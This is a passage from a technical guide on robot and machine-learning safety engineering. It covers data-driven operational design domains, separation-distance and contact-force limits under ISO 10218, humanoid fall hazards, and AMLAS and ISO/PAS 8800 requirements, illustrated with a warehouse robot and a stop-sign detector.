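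The simplest region would be the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. But the hull also includes the gaps. If a company has records from a dim cold store at −20 °C and a bright hall at 20 °C, the hull covers everything on the line between them, although no robot has ever worked there. The new method stays closer to the data:

1. The developers set aside a random part of the records for calibration. Among the rest, they merge records that are closer together than the recording equipment can resolve. Without this, a robot parked for an hour would count as thousands of separate observations.
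2. Around each remaining record, called an anchor, the program places a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For anchor i, this affinity is αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ), where k runs over the attributes and vᵢₖ sets the squared width.
3. The program calculates the widths from the data as vᵢₖ = d̃² · ln N · exp(−dᵢₖ / d̃), with a small lower limit. Here N is the number of anchors, d̃ the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ this anchor's distance to its own neighbour along attribute k. With 1,000 anchors, the widest function spans about 2.6 median gaps, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. Isolated anchors get much narrower functions, so one odd record adds little to the region.
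4. The program combines the functions into a single affinity, α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)). Two anchors that contribute 0.5 and 0.4 at some point give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
5. If the developers also have records of conditions that must stay outside, the program finds the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the function that contributes most to it. It repeats this until all of them are below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends.
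6. The calibration records then set the threshold for membership. With 99 of them and a budget of 10% for wrongly excluded conditions, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them.

The procedure always produces the same region from the same inputs, whatever the order of the records, so an auditor can reproduce it. This is its main advantage over established statistical methods, several of which matched the known region as well or slightly better in two-dimensional tests. The convex hull did much worse on some shapes. Christensen and colleagues measured the overlap between the drawn and known regions, where 1 is a perfect match. For two separate discs, their method scored 0.855 and the hull 0.488.

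They then applied the method to two experimental collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one that tells the pilot to climb or descend and one that tells the pilot to turn. They had 622,110 recorded states for the first and 385,925 for the second, and they knew the official ODD of both. They tested a million points for each system, and more than 99% of the points the method accepted lay inside the official ODD. But with the limit set at 10%, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the official ODD for the first system and 46% for the second. That limit applies to conditions like those in the records, which don't cover large parts of the official ODD.

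High precision was also easier to achieve because both official ODDs are plain boxes, with a range for each variable and no excluded combinations. A method that stays close to recorded points is unlikely to accept many points outside such a box. In a separate, more demanding experiment, Christensen and colleagues excluded the states in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from the excluded region, and the new method accepted 4.2%. The new method's figure fell to 0.55% when they supplied records from that region as conditions to exclude.

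More attributes make the problem harder. In a synthetic test with five dimensions, 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. With the calibration in step 6, it rejected at least 93% of outside points across three test shapes, including the five-dimensional one. However, the method's formal guarantee limits only how often it wrongly excludes a condition, not how often it wrongly accepts one.

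A more basic limitation is that the region shows where a machine has operated, which may differ from where it is safe. If robots have driven past a blind corner for months and avoided accidents only by luck, the region still includes that corner. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after the data were collected. They offer the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement.

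For the warehouse robot, the method would work best on measured quantities such as light and aisle width. Posture and clothing are categories, which the method handles by numbering them and treating the difference between two numbers as a distance. This is defensible for the climb and descend commands in the aircraft data, where neighbouring numbers stand for similar commands. For clothing, it would treat a raincoat as closer to a hooded jacket than to an apron only because of their order in the list. The manufacturer could still run the method on the numerical attributes and compare the result with its experts' table. It could then collect more data on conditions that the table permits but the records never contain.

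### The warehouse robot's ODD

The table below gives an illustrative ODD for the robot's person detector. Each row lists a person who checks that attribute, because the robot senses some attributes poorly and others not at all.

| Attribute | Permitted | Who checks it, and how | What the robot can sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle width | At least 2.5 m clear | The site manager measures after every change to the racks | Clear width near the floor, but not loads that overhang higher up |
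| Lighting | 200 to 1,000 lux, no direct sun | An electrician measures every aisle each quarter | Light at the robot's own position |
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | The shift leader walks the aisles before each shift | Wheel slip, once it has begun |
| Clothing | Everyday clothes or workwear, with a high-visibility vest | A supervisor checks at the entrance | Nothing reliable |
| Human postures | Standing, walking, bending, kneeling | The manufacturer tests each posture; the site manager watches how people pick goods | Nothing reliable |

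The manufacturer adds one rule combining light level and speed, which allows the robot to drive only at reduced speed between 200 and 300 lux. Anything the table does not list, including forklifts and visiting schoolchildren, is outside the ODD until somebody has assessed it.

People lying on the floor are missing from the last row because the developers had too few images of them. But the manufacturer cannot leave them out of the whole robot's ODD, since nobody can predict when a worker will collapse. The scanner has to detect them, and its plane near the floor is well placed to do so. EASA's two levels allow the robot's operational domain to include someone lying down even though the detector's ODD does not.

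### Where an ODD goes wrong

The last two rows of the table illustrate the most common weakness. A robot cannot report that a worker is wearing something unfamiliar if it has not detected the worker. Connected Places Catapult notes that any system for monitoring an ODD has its own design specification, so it may miss an exit that its designers did not foresee. Neither BSI's 2020 text nor ISO 34503 covers requirements for monitoring the attributes, which a later section discusses. This failure typically shows up as an accident or near miss during which the robot's log shows normal operation. A site can look for it earlier by comparing the shift leader's inspections with the logs from the same hours. If the shift leader found a wet floor on six mornings and the robots recorded wheel slip on only one, the robots' logs will not reveal most floor problems.

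Limits on gradual quantities such as light level cause different problems. The detector's misses probably become more frequent all the way down from 400 lux, with no sudden change at the manufacturer's limit of 200. Robots will then stop and restart repeatedly in an aisle where the light hovers around the limit, and misses will be concentrated just inside it. Having the robot stop at 200 lux and resume only at 230 prevents the repeated restarts. To address the misses, the manufacturer has to measure the miss rate at several light levels and test heavily near the limit, because an average over the permitted range hides the higher rate there. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their affinity score for graded warnings as a machine moves away from familiar conditions. That could help, but the score measures resemblance to past records, and a detector can also perform badly in familiar conditions.

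Combinations are harder to find, since every attribute may be within its range. Suppose that 5% of encounters involve a kneeling worker, 5% take place below 250 lux, and in 4% the worker's vest is hidden under a dark jacket or a load. If these were independent, all three would coincide in one encounter in 10,000. A test of 3,000 encounters would have about a 74% chance of containing no such case, but a fleet of 50 robots with 20,000 encounters each per year would meet about 100 a year. The true number is probably higher, because people kneel at the lowest shelves, where the light is poorest. The overall miss rate can meet its target even when most of the misses share the same few circumstances, so investigators should record every attribute for each miss and look for clusters.

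Filtering test scenarios by tag can accidentally exclude some that are within the operational design domain (ODD). Connected Places Catapult describes a vehicle that is not allowed to turn right at roundabouts. A database search that removes every scenario tagged with both "right turn" and "roundabout" also removes one in which the vehicle turns right at a T-junction and later left at a roundabout. That scenario is within the ODD, and nobody would notice that the vehicle had never been tested on it.

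The last problem arises when a manufacturer defines the ODD narrowly, which makes the validity claim easier to support, and the site then operates the machine outside it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Connected Places Catapult notes that the roads in a vehicle's mapped area will change as authorities rebuild them, and it recommends that the ODD state which changes are acceptable. Similarly, a company might add a night shift in a warehouse where the ODD covers only daytime work.

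Even a small share of working time outside the ODD can matter. Suppose the robots spend 3% of their working hours below 200 lux, where the detector misses one encounter in 50 instead of one in 1,000. If encounters are spread evenly over the hours, the average miss rate rises by 57%, and those hours account for 38% of all misses. The manufacturer's claim would remain formally correct because it doesn't cover operation below 200 lux, but the workers would still be exposed to the risk. Somebody could detect the problem by adding up the hours outside the limits in the light sensors' logs. Other signs are frequent stops and staff who have learned to override them. If a site regularly operates outside the ODD, the manufacturer has to extend the detector's ODD with new data and tests, or the site has to change its lighting.

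## Setting speed, distance and force limits for robots near people

A machine's operating envelope combines its operational design domain (ODD) with limits on its behaviour, mainly its speed, its distance from people and the force of any contact. Designers have two main ways to let a moving robot share space with people. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as somebody approaches and stops before contact. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently enough not to hurt them. Heavy or fast machines generally need speed and separation monitoring, while an arm that hands parts to a worker needs power and force limiting because it has to come close.

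### Which standard applies

ISO published the first detailed rules for both methods in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared it with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, and found that the new edition includes most of it. The material is mainly in Part 2, which is for companies that install robots. The formula for the separation distance is now in a binding annex. The contact limits for 29 regions of the body and the method for measuring contact are in annexes that are for guidance only. But the main text requires installers to measure forces and pressures, so in practice they will probably use the listed limits.

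The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. An arm that is harmless carrying a cardboard box could injure someone when carrying a sheet of metal at the same speed.

ISO 10218 covers robot arms, including arms mounted on a mobile base, but not the hazards of the base driving around. Several other standards and drafts cover mobile robots.

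| Machine | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms in industry | ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | New edition in 2025 |
| Driverless industrial trucks | ISO 3691-4 | Edition of 2023 |
| Other industrial mobile robots | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft |
| Industrial robots that balance actively | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| Personal care and service robots outside industry | ISO 13482 | In force |

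The warehouse robot has no arm and falls under ISO 3691-4, so the separation formula in ISO 10218 does not bind its manufacturer. But the formula is simple mechanics and applies equally well to a vehicle. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the standards for mobile robots set no fixed distance from people and instead rely on a calculation of the space the robot needs to stop.

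### Calculating the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between a moving robot and a person that still lets the robot stop in time. In simplified form, it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed towards the robot, and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within the distance until the brakes act, and T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop. B is the braking distance. C, the intrusion distance, allows for any part of the body that is closer to the robot than the part the sensor detects. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

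For the warehouse robot, suppose people walk at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, the robot brakes at a = 1.5 m/s², C is 0.2 m and Z is 0.1 m. A robot moving at speed v_r takes v_r/a to stop and covers v_r²/(2a) while braking. At 1.5 m/s, that is one second and 0.75 m.

| Part of the distance (m, rounded) | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walk while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.92 | 0.85 |
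| Robot's travel before the brakes act | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Braking distance | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Intrusion distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Position errors | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **3.27** | **1.34** |

More than half of each total comes from the person's movement. The robot's speed affects this part too, because a faster robot takes longer to stop and the person keeps walking in the meantime.

The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions used in the formula. If a worker runs at 3 m/s, the distance at full speed rises from 3.27 m to 4.95 m. If instead a wet floor halves the robot's braking, the distance rises from 3.27 m to 5.62 m, which is one reason why the robot's ODD requires dry concrete. The intrusion distance of 0.2 m suits cameras that can see the whole body. The scanner near the floor detects only ankles, and a worker bending forward might have their head 0.8 m closer to the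 robot than their ankles, so a robot that relied on the scanner alone would need 3.87 m.

Researchers do not always choose cautious values. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a top human speed of 0.8 m/s because the experiment's workspace was small. Assuming 1.6 m/s would have made the required distance about 18 cm longer, which is a large difference when an arm is working within reach of someone's hands.

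### How far the perception must be valid

The speed limit determines how far away the robot has to recognise people reliably. The person detector must work at 3.27 m if the limit is 1.5 m/s, but only at 1.34 m if it is 0.5 m/s. With the camera's focal length of 600 pixels, a kneeling worker one metre tall appears about 180 pixels high at the longer distance and about 450 at the shorter one. Halving or quartering the speed can therefore make detection much easier without any retraining.

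This requires changing the validity claim from the first section, which covered encounters with people within four metres. A detector that first reports a worker at two metres has detected the encounter, but too late for a robot at full speed. The manufacturer should count an encounter as a success only if the detector reports the person before the gap falls below 3.27 m. The robot and the person can approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s, so the gap can shrink from 4 m to 3.27 m in less than a quarter of a second. At ten images a second, the detector gets two or three images in that time.

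Developers often suppress false alarms by waiting until the detector gives the same result on several images. If the robot waits for three more images before braking, its reaction time rises to 0.5 seconds and the separation distance to 4.20 m, which is beyond the range covered by the manufacturer's claims. A filter that improves the detector's test results can therefore make the robot less safe, unless the manufacturer also lowers the robot's speed.

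To find the highest permissible speed at a given gap d, engineers rearrange the formula:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C − Z)) − aT_r − v_h

If shelving hides everything more than 1.5 m ahead, the robot may drive at no more than 0.6 m/s, however good its detector is. This limit must be fixed for that part of the warehouse, because a robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and slows only when it detects someone needs to detect them at 3.27 m, and the shelving blocks its view at that distance. The ODD rule for light between 200 and 300 lux must also be a fixed limit. Because the robot always drives slowly in that light, its detector has to work only at short range.

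### The cost of keeping a distance

A robot in an aisle 2.5 m wide cannot stay 3.27 m away from a worker it needs to pass. If it passes 1 m from the worker, the formula limits its speed to 0.28 m/s, even when the worker is standing still and does not intend to step into its path.

Many robot cells apply the method with a laser scanner and two zones, as *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes. The robot stops when someone enters the inner zone and runs at normal speed when the outer zone is clear. When someone is in the outer zone but not the inner one, the robot's speed rises linearly with their distance. For the warehouse robot, a ramp from zero at 0.62 m to full speed at 3.27 m would never exceed the formula's speed limit, but the robot would sometimes move more slowly than the formula allows. At 1.95 m, for example, the ramp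 allows 0.75 m/s and the formula allows 0.86 m/s.

The same work proposes tracking where people stand in a cell and redrawing the zones to match. This could recover floor space and time, but past positions do not show where somebody might step in future, so the distance calculation still has to hold for anyone who walks in from an unusual direction.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, measured how much the cautious assumptions can slow a robot. They simulated an arm repeating a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near a person whose movements they had recorded. Under the standard rule, which assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed the task 41 times. Their alternative measures the person's acceleration and predicts how small the gap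 between person and arm would become if the arm started an emergency stop now. The controller recalculates this gap 500 times a second and allows only movements that keep it above a minimum.

With this rule and the freedom to swerve, the arm completed 994 laps, but it strayed far from its intended path. A second version restricted the arm to a tube around the path, which reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real robot. The comparison with the standard rule does not show how much of the gain came from better prediction, because the arm could not swerve under that rule. A vehicle in a narrow aisle also has little room to swerve.

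The new rule also depends more on perception, because it needs the person's speed and acceleration as well as their distance, which is all the standard rule needs. The researchers obtained the speed and acceleration from a camera system that locates 18 points on the body. If that system wrongly detects that someone is slowing down, the arm will move too fast. Parma and colleagues note that certified sensors for tracking people have begun to reach the market. Such a sensor would have to supply these values before a manufacturer could rely on them for protection.

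### Limiting the force of contact

ISO 10218 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part against something, so the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. People tolerate a brief force better than a sustained one of the same strength, so the limits for transient contact are higher. The standard sets limits for both force and pressure for each of 29 body regions, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a blunt surface does.

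A simple model shows what such limits mean for a vehicle. Treat the part of the body as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot has mass m_r and the person m_p, the peak force in a free collision at speed v is

F = v√(μk), where μ = m_r m_p / (m_r + m_p)

Suppose, for illustration, that the loaded warehouse robot weighs 300 kg and the worker 75 kg, the worker's lower leg has a stiffness of 60 N per millimetre, and the force limit for a brief blow there is 260 N. At 1.5 m/s the force would be about 2,850 N, eleven times the limit. The robot would have to slow to about 0.14 m/s to stay within the limit.

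Making the robot lighter hardly raises its permissible speed. At 150 kg, it could still drive at only 0.15 m/s, because the result depends mostly on the worker's mass. A soft bumper that reduces the combined stiffness to a quarter has more effect, doubling the permissible speed to 0.27 m/s. This is almost exactly the speed at which the separation formula lets the robot pass a worker at one metre.

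Clamping is far worse because a worker whose leg is pinned against a rack cannot move with the blow, so the leg has to absorb all of the robot's motion. With a limit of 130 N for lasting pressure, the permissible speed for the robot without a bumper falls to 0.03 m/s, and this doesn't account for any further push from its motors. A heavy vehicle therefore has to avoid people, with its bumper only as a last layer of protection. Hartmann and colleagues also expect separation monitoring or fences to remain the better choice for many fast applications.

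For a light arm, designers can meet the limits by rounding edges, enlarging surfaces and adding padding. The installer must then measure the force and pressure of contact by driving the robot into an instrument that imitates the relevant body part with a spring and a layer of damping material. The installer tests the points and speeds that seem most dangerous. ISO 10218 also requires a separate risk assessment for contact with the face or head, which matters for workers who bend or kneel near a machine.

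### The evidence behind the pain limits

The limits mark the onset of pain, which usually begins well before injury. This provides a safety margin and lets researchers test volunteers. For the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until each reported pain. For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 set the limits for brief blows at twice those for lasting pressure. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218 retained the values.

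Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* overstates the case when it describes these levels as "proven to not cause pain". People differ in their sensitivity, so a single limit for each part of the body will be too high for some of them. Healthy adults are also a poor guide to what other people can tolerate. ISO limits the standard to workplaces with working adults and no public access, and the volunteers represent those adults reasonably well. A manufacturer that applied the same limits to a robot in a retirement home would be assuming that frail skin and bones tolerate as much as the volunteers did.

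The measurements have also drawn criticism. Hartmann and colleagues cite two reviews, from 2021 and 2025, that examine the measuring approach critically, and they point out that installers have to choose the critical points from experience. Two installers could therefore test the same arm at different points and reach different conclusions. Hartmann and colleagues suggest using simulation to find the worst points, which would make the choice less arbitrary if the simulation modeled the robot's dynamics accurately.

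A slow, light arm with rounded surfaces can stay far below the limits, so these weaknesses matter less for it than for a robot whose installer raises the speed until the measured force is just under the limit.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The calculations above assume that a robot becomes harmless once it stops. An arm bolted to the floor or a wheeled robot can apply its brakes and cut the power, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. Prather and Keller, writing for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, conclude that even a humanoid with all its joints locked must be assumed unstable.

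They put the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m as it falls, it releases about 450 joules. The loaded warehouse robot has about 340 joules of kinetic energy at full speed. A speed limit reduces the wheeled robot's energy but not the energy the humanoid releases when it falls from standing. A falling humanoid can also hit someone about 1.6 m from its feet, or further away if its arms are outstretched, so a safe distance has to include the robot's height.

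One answer is to have the robot reach a stable pose before it switches off. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics, which drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass and so reduces the energy of any fall that follows. But the separation formula should include the time it takes to kneel. If a robot needs two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before it has finished. The robot also needs power and working balance control throughout, so this method fails if the battery is dead or a leg joint is broken.

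Stopping a robot can create new hazards. If it loses its footing, it may take a quick step or swing an arm to recover, and either movement could hit someone. Most safety standards do not allow a stop to introduce new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid may be unable to comply, because the movement that prevents a fall may itself be hazardous. Whether falling or recovering is more dangerous depends on where people are standing, so stopping safely depends partly on the robot's perception.

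Integrity levels are a poor fit for the problem of keeping a robot balanced. For important safety functions on industrial robots, ISO 10218 typically requires PL d, which limits dangerous failures per hour. But balance also depends on the floor, the load, the task and any push the robot receives, so a robot can fall even when every part is working. Prather and Keller therefore argue for measuring how often the robot recovers its balance under stated conditions, and for analysing functional insufficiencies as carmakers do under ISO 21448. The hardware still needs an integrity level because a motor can fail even in good conditions.

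### The draft standard for self-balancing robots

None of the established international standards fills this gap. According to BSI's record of the proposal for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industry. An American standard, R15.08-1, could in principle include legged robots, but Prather and Keller note that it covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

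ISO 25785-1 is meant to close the gap. It was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 ISO had opened consultation on a committee draft, which national bodies comment on before a wider vote. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), published in December, still describes the standards for humanoids as under development. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

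The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots that people ride, wear or steer by remote control, and hazards from loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular tasks. A humanoid sold for household use would fall outside both parts. ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for such settings, but Prather and Keller find that that standard deals with stability only in general terms and relies on tests designed for wheelchairs.

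The working group has to decide how much the standard should prescribe. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the drafting, describes avoiding overly prescriptive requirements as a central challenge. Novanta says the aim is to define the safety outcome and let manufacturers choose how to achieve it, leaving room for rapid advances in control systems. For example, a rule that every robot must kneel before switching off would be easy to check but might exclude a better design.

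Prather and Keller describe the opposite difficulty. Without agreed tests, each manufacturer has to prove by its own methods that its robot is safe enough, and customers cannot easily compare the results. They want standard measures of stability, but admit that testing every combination of robot, task and surroundings would be barely practicable. A standard could partly address both concerns by leaving the stopping method open but specifying the test conditions. Every manufacturer would have to measure how often its robot falls, and how far away it can hit someone, under the same pushes, floors and loads.

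*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests measure capability, but a robot that climbs stairs well may still fall dangerously when it loses power. China has proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

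According to Novanta, the ISO project has three years from July 2025, which would put publication around July 2028, and the second part will need its own drafting. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that humanoids would leave their safety cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028. If both schedules hold, the first of these robots will work beside people before the standard is published. Until then, a manufacturer that cannot show how its robot behaves when it loses power can still keep people farther away than the robot could reach if it fell.

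## Setting requirements for the learned component and its training data

At full speed, the warehouse robot's person detector has to recognise people at least 3.27 m away. The manufacturer must also decide how often the detector may fail to do so, and turn that limit into requirements that developers can train for and test. AMLAS, York's method for building a learned component's safety argument, divides this work into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what developers produce at each stage. The right-hand column below applies this to the robot.

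| Stage | What the developers produce | For the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the component, the system and the surroundings; the safety requirements that fall to the component | The highest tolerable rate of missed encounters |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements in measurable terms, with evidence that they preserve the original intent | Detection rates for each posture and light level |
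| 3. Data | Data requirements and the reasons for them; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team made the data | Labelled images of people leaning, bending and kneeling |
| 4. Training | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The chosen detector and the reasons for choosing it |
| 5. Verification | Test results on data that the developers have not used, and a justification of those data | Results from staged encounters |
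| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about hardware and surroundings; results of tests on the finished system | The miss rate on the robot's own computer |

Developers often have to return to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may need different robustness requirements and more data. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, an emergency braking system for pedestrians and a system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were particularly difficult in the sepsis project, where clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe.

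### From a hazard to a triggering condition

The requirements start from a hazard analysis of the whole machine. One hazard is that the robot drives into a worker leaning out of a rack. Engineers work backwards from this hazard to its possible causes, which include faults, such as a loose camera cable, and functional insufficiencies in the detector. ISO 21448 has a procedure for finding the triggering conditions that expose a functional insufficiency. The standard applies to road vehicles, but the robot's manufacturer can also use the procedure.

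Engineers list the known weaknesses of the camera and the detector and ask which situations would expose them. For example, a worker walking quickly across a dim aisle may appear blurred. They also go through the conditions permitted by the operational design domain (ODD) and ask how each could affect the images. For example, the ODD permits kneeling, and a kneeling worker may be half hidden behind a pallet.

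For each triggering condition, the manufacturer can improve the detector, add another sensor, narrow the ODD, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. These measures work only for conditions somebody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers can work through a list of known hazardous scenarios, but they have to look for the unknown ones, for instance through long trials in varied conditions, and estimate the remaining risk. Nobody can prove that the list is complete. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The system could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

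### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Engineers who have allocated a safety requirement to a learned component in a road vehicle can turn to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and extends both standards to the component itself. The additions include a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a lifecycle for the component and its data, and a method for deriving the component's requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some components that ISO 21448 does not, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on perceiving the surroundings. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

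*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification to another such component, which estimates the charge left in a battery. The developers first decide which parts of the system can stay under ISO 26262 and which need the additional guidance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists several possible sources of requirements for the learned part: the requirements on the whole system, the definition of the possible inputs, the safety analyses, and any insufficiencies found in operation.

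Under ISO/PAS 8800, the component's developers must also report back to the designers of the whole machine if the component misses a requirement or meets it for only some of its inputs. For example, if the robot's detector cannot find people half hidden behind pallets, its developers must report the problem instead of only averaging those cases into an overall score. The manufacturer can then lower the robot's speed near pallets or add a sensor.

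The specification gives less help with deciding what number to allocate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for its components. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. ISO has marked the specification for revision. According to the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), ISO registered two parts of a full international standard on the same subject in October 2026: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

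### Sorting AI by its role and by the available methods

Before allocating a demanding requirement to a learned component, a manufacturer needs to know whether anyone could show that the component meets it. For this purpose, ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report for all industries, classifies AI on two scales, one for its role and one for how far existing methods can assure it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text.

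| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A person detector that applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A diagnostic model that reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write the braking software |
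| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make decisions automatically | A tool that helps to write the diagnostic software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but affects it indirectly | A route planner that keeps robots out of busy aisles |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that predicts when batteries will wear out |

The other scale has three classes. Developers can assure Class I technology with existing functional safety standards alone. For Class II, they need to supplement those standards with other methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods. A single component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to Class II or III.

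The robot's detector is at level A1 because it is the only protection for a worker leaning out of a rack. If the manufacturer fitted a certified sensor that covered the whole volume in front of the robot, the detector could be used only to slow the robot earlier, and its level would drop to C. The class is harder to determine because the report has no numerical test that separates Class II from Class III. The result depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, which is what the manufacturer wanted to find out. The classification still helps identify uses to avoid. The report offers no solution for Class III technology at any level except D, and it assumes that the component stops learning before release.

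ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements as well as guidance. They abandoned the original single-document project in May 2024, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. They now plan three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The second part gives guidance and the third gives examples. The comment period for a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Until the first part appears, manufacturers outside the car industry have no international functional safety standard with detailed requirements for learned components.

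### The stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025) traces one requirement from the vehicle down to the data in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by BSI. In the example, a self-driving vehicle must stop at stop signs, and it has a camera and a learned component that finds road signs. Paterson and colleagues use the same example to explain AMLAS.

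Safety engineers first decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent driver. They then divide that number by the number of signs the vehicle will pass over that distance to get the proportion it may miss. Hawkins gives neither number. To use invented figures, if the vehicle may miss one sign per 1,000 miles and passes 100 signs over that distance, it may miss one sign in 100.

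The camera produces many frames as the vehicle approaches a sign, so the engineers work out how many detections the vehicle needs and how far away they must begin. The example arrives at three requirements:

- **Missed signs.** The component must correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames in which there is one within 80 metres.
- **False detections.** The probability of detecting a stop sign on the route where there is none must be below 1% in each frame. A vehicle that brakes for an advertising board could be hit from behind.
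- **Location.** The component must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway should not stop those staying on it.

The 80 metres have to be enough for the vehicle to stop from its highest speed with its worst braking. If the vehicle takes one second to react and then brakes gently at 3 m/s², it can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 69 km/h. On faster roads, the component would have to detect the sign from farther away.

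The false-detection limit above uses Paterson and colleagues' wording. Hawkins writes that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". A developer could read this as allowing false detections in 98% of frames, or as banning only those reported with more than 99% confidence. Neither reading would prevent the vehicle from braking unnecessarily, so even a numerical requirement needs careful review.

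### Translating the requirements into a metric

The developers next need a measure they can calculate during training. Both guides use mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many of the signs the component finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the box the component draws overlaps enough with the one a human labeller drew. Developers measure this overlap as intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The performance requirement is an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

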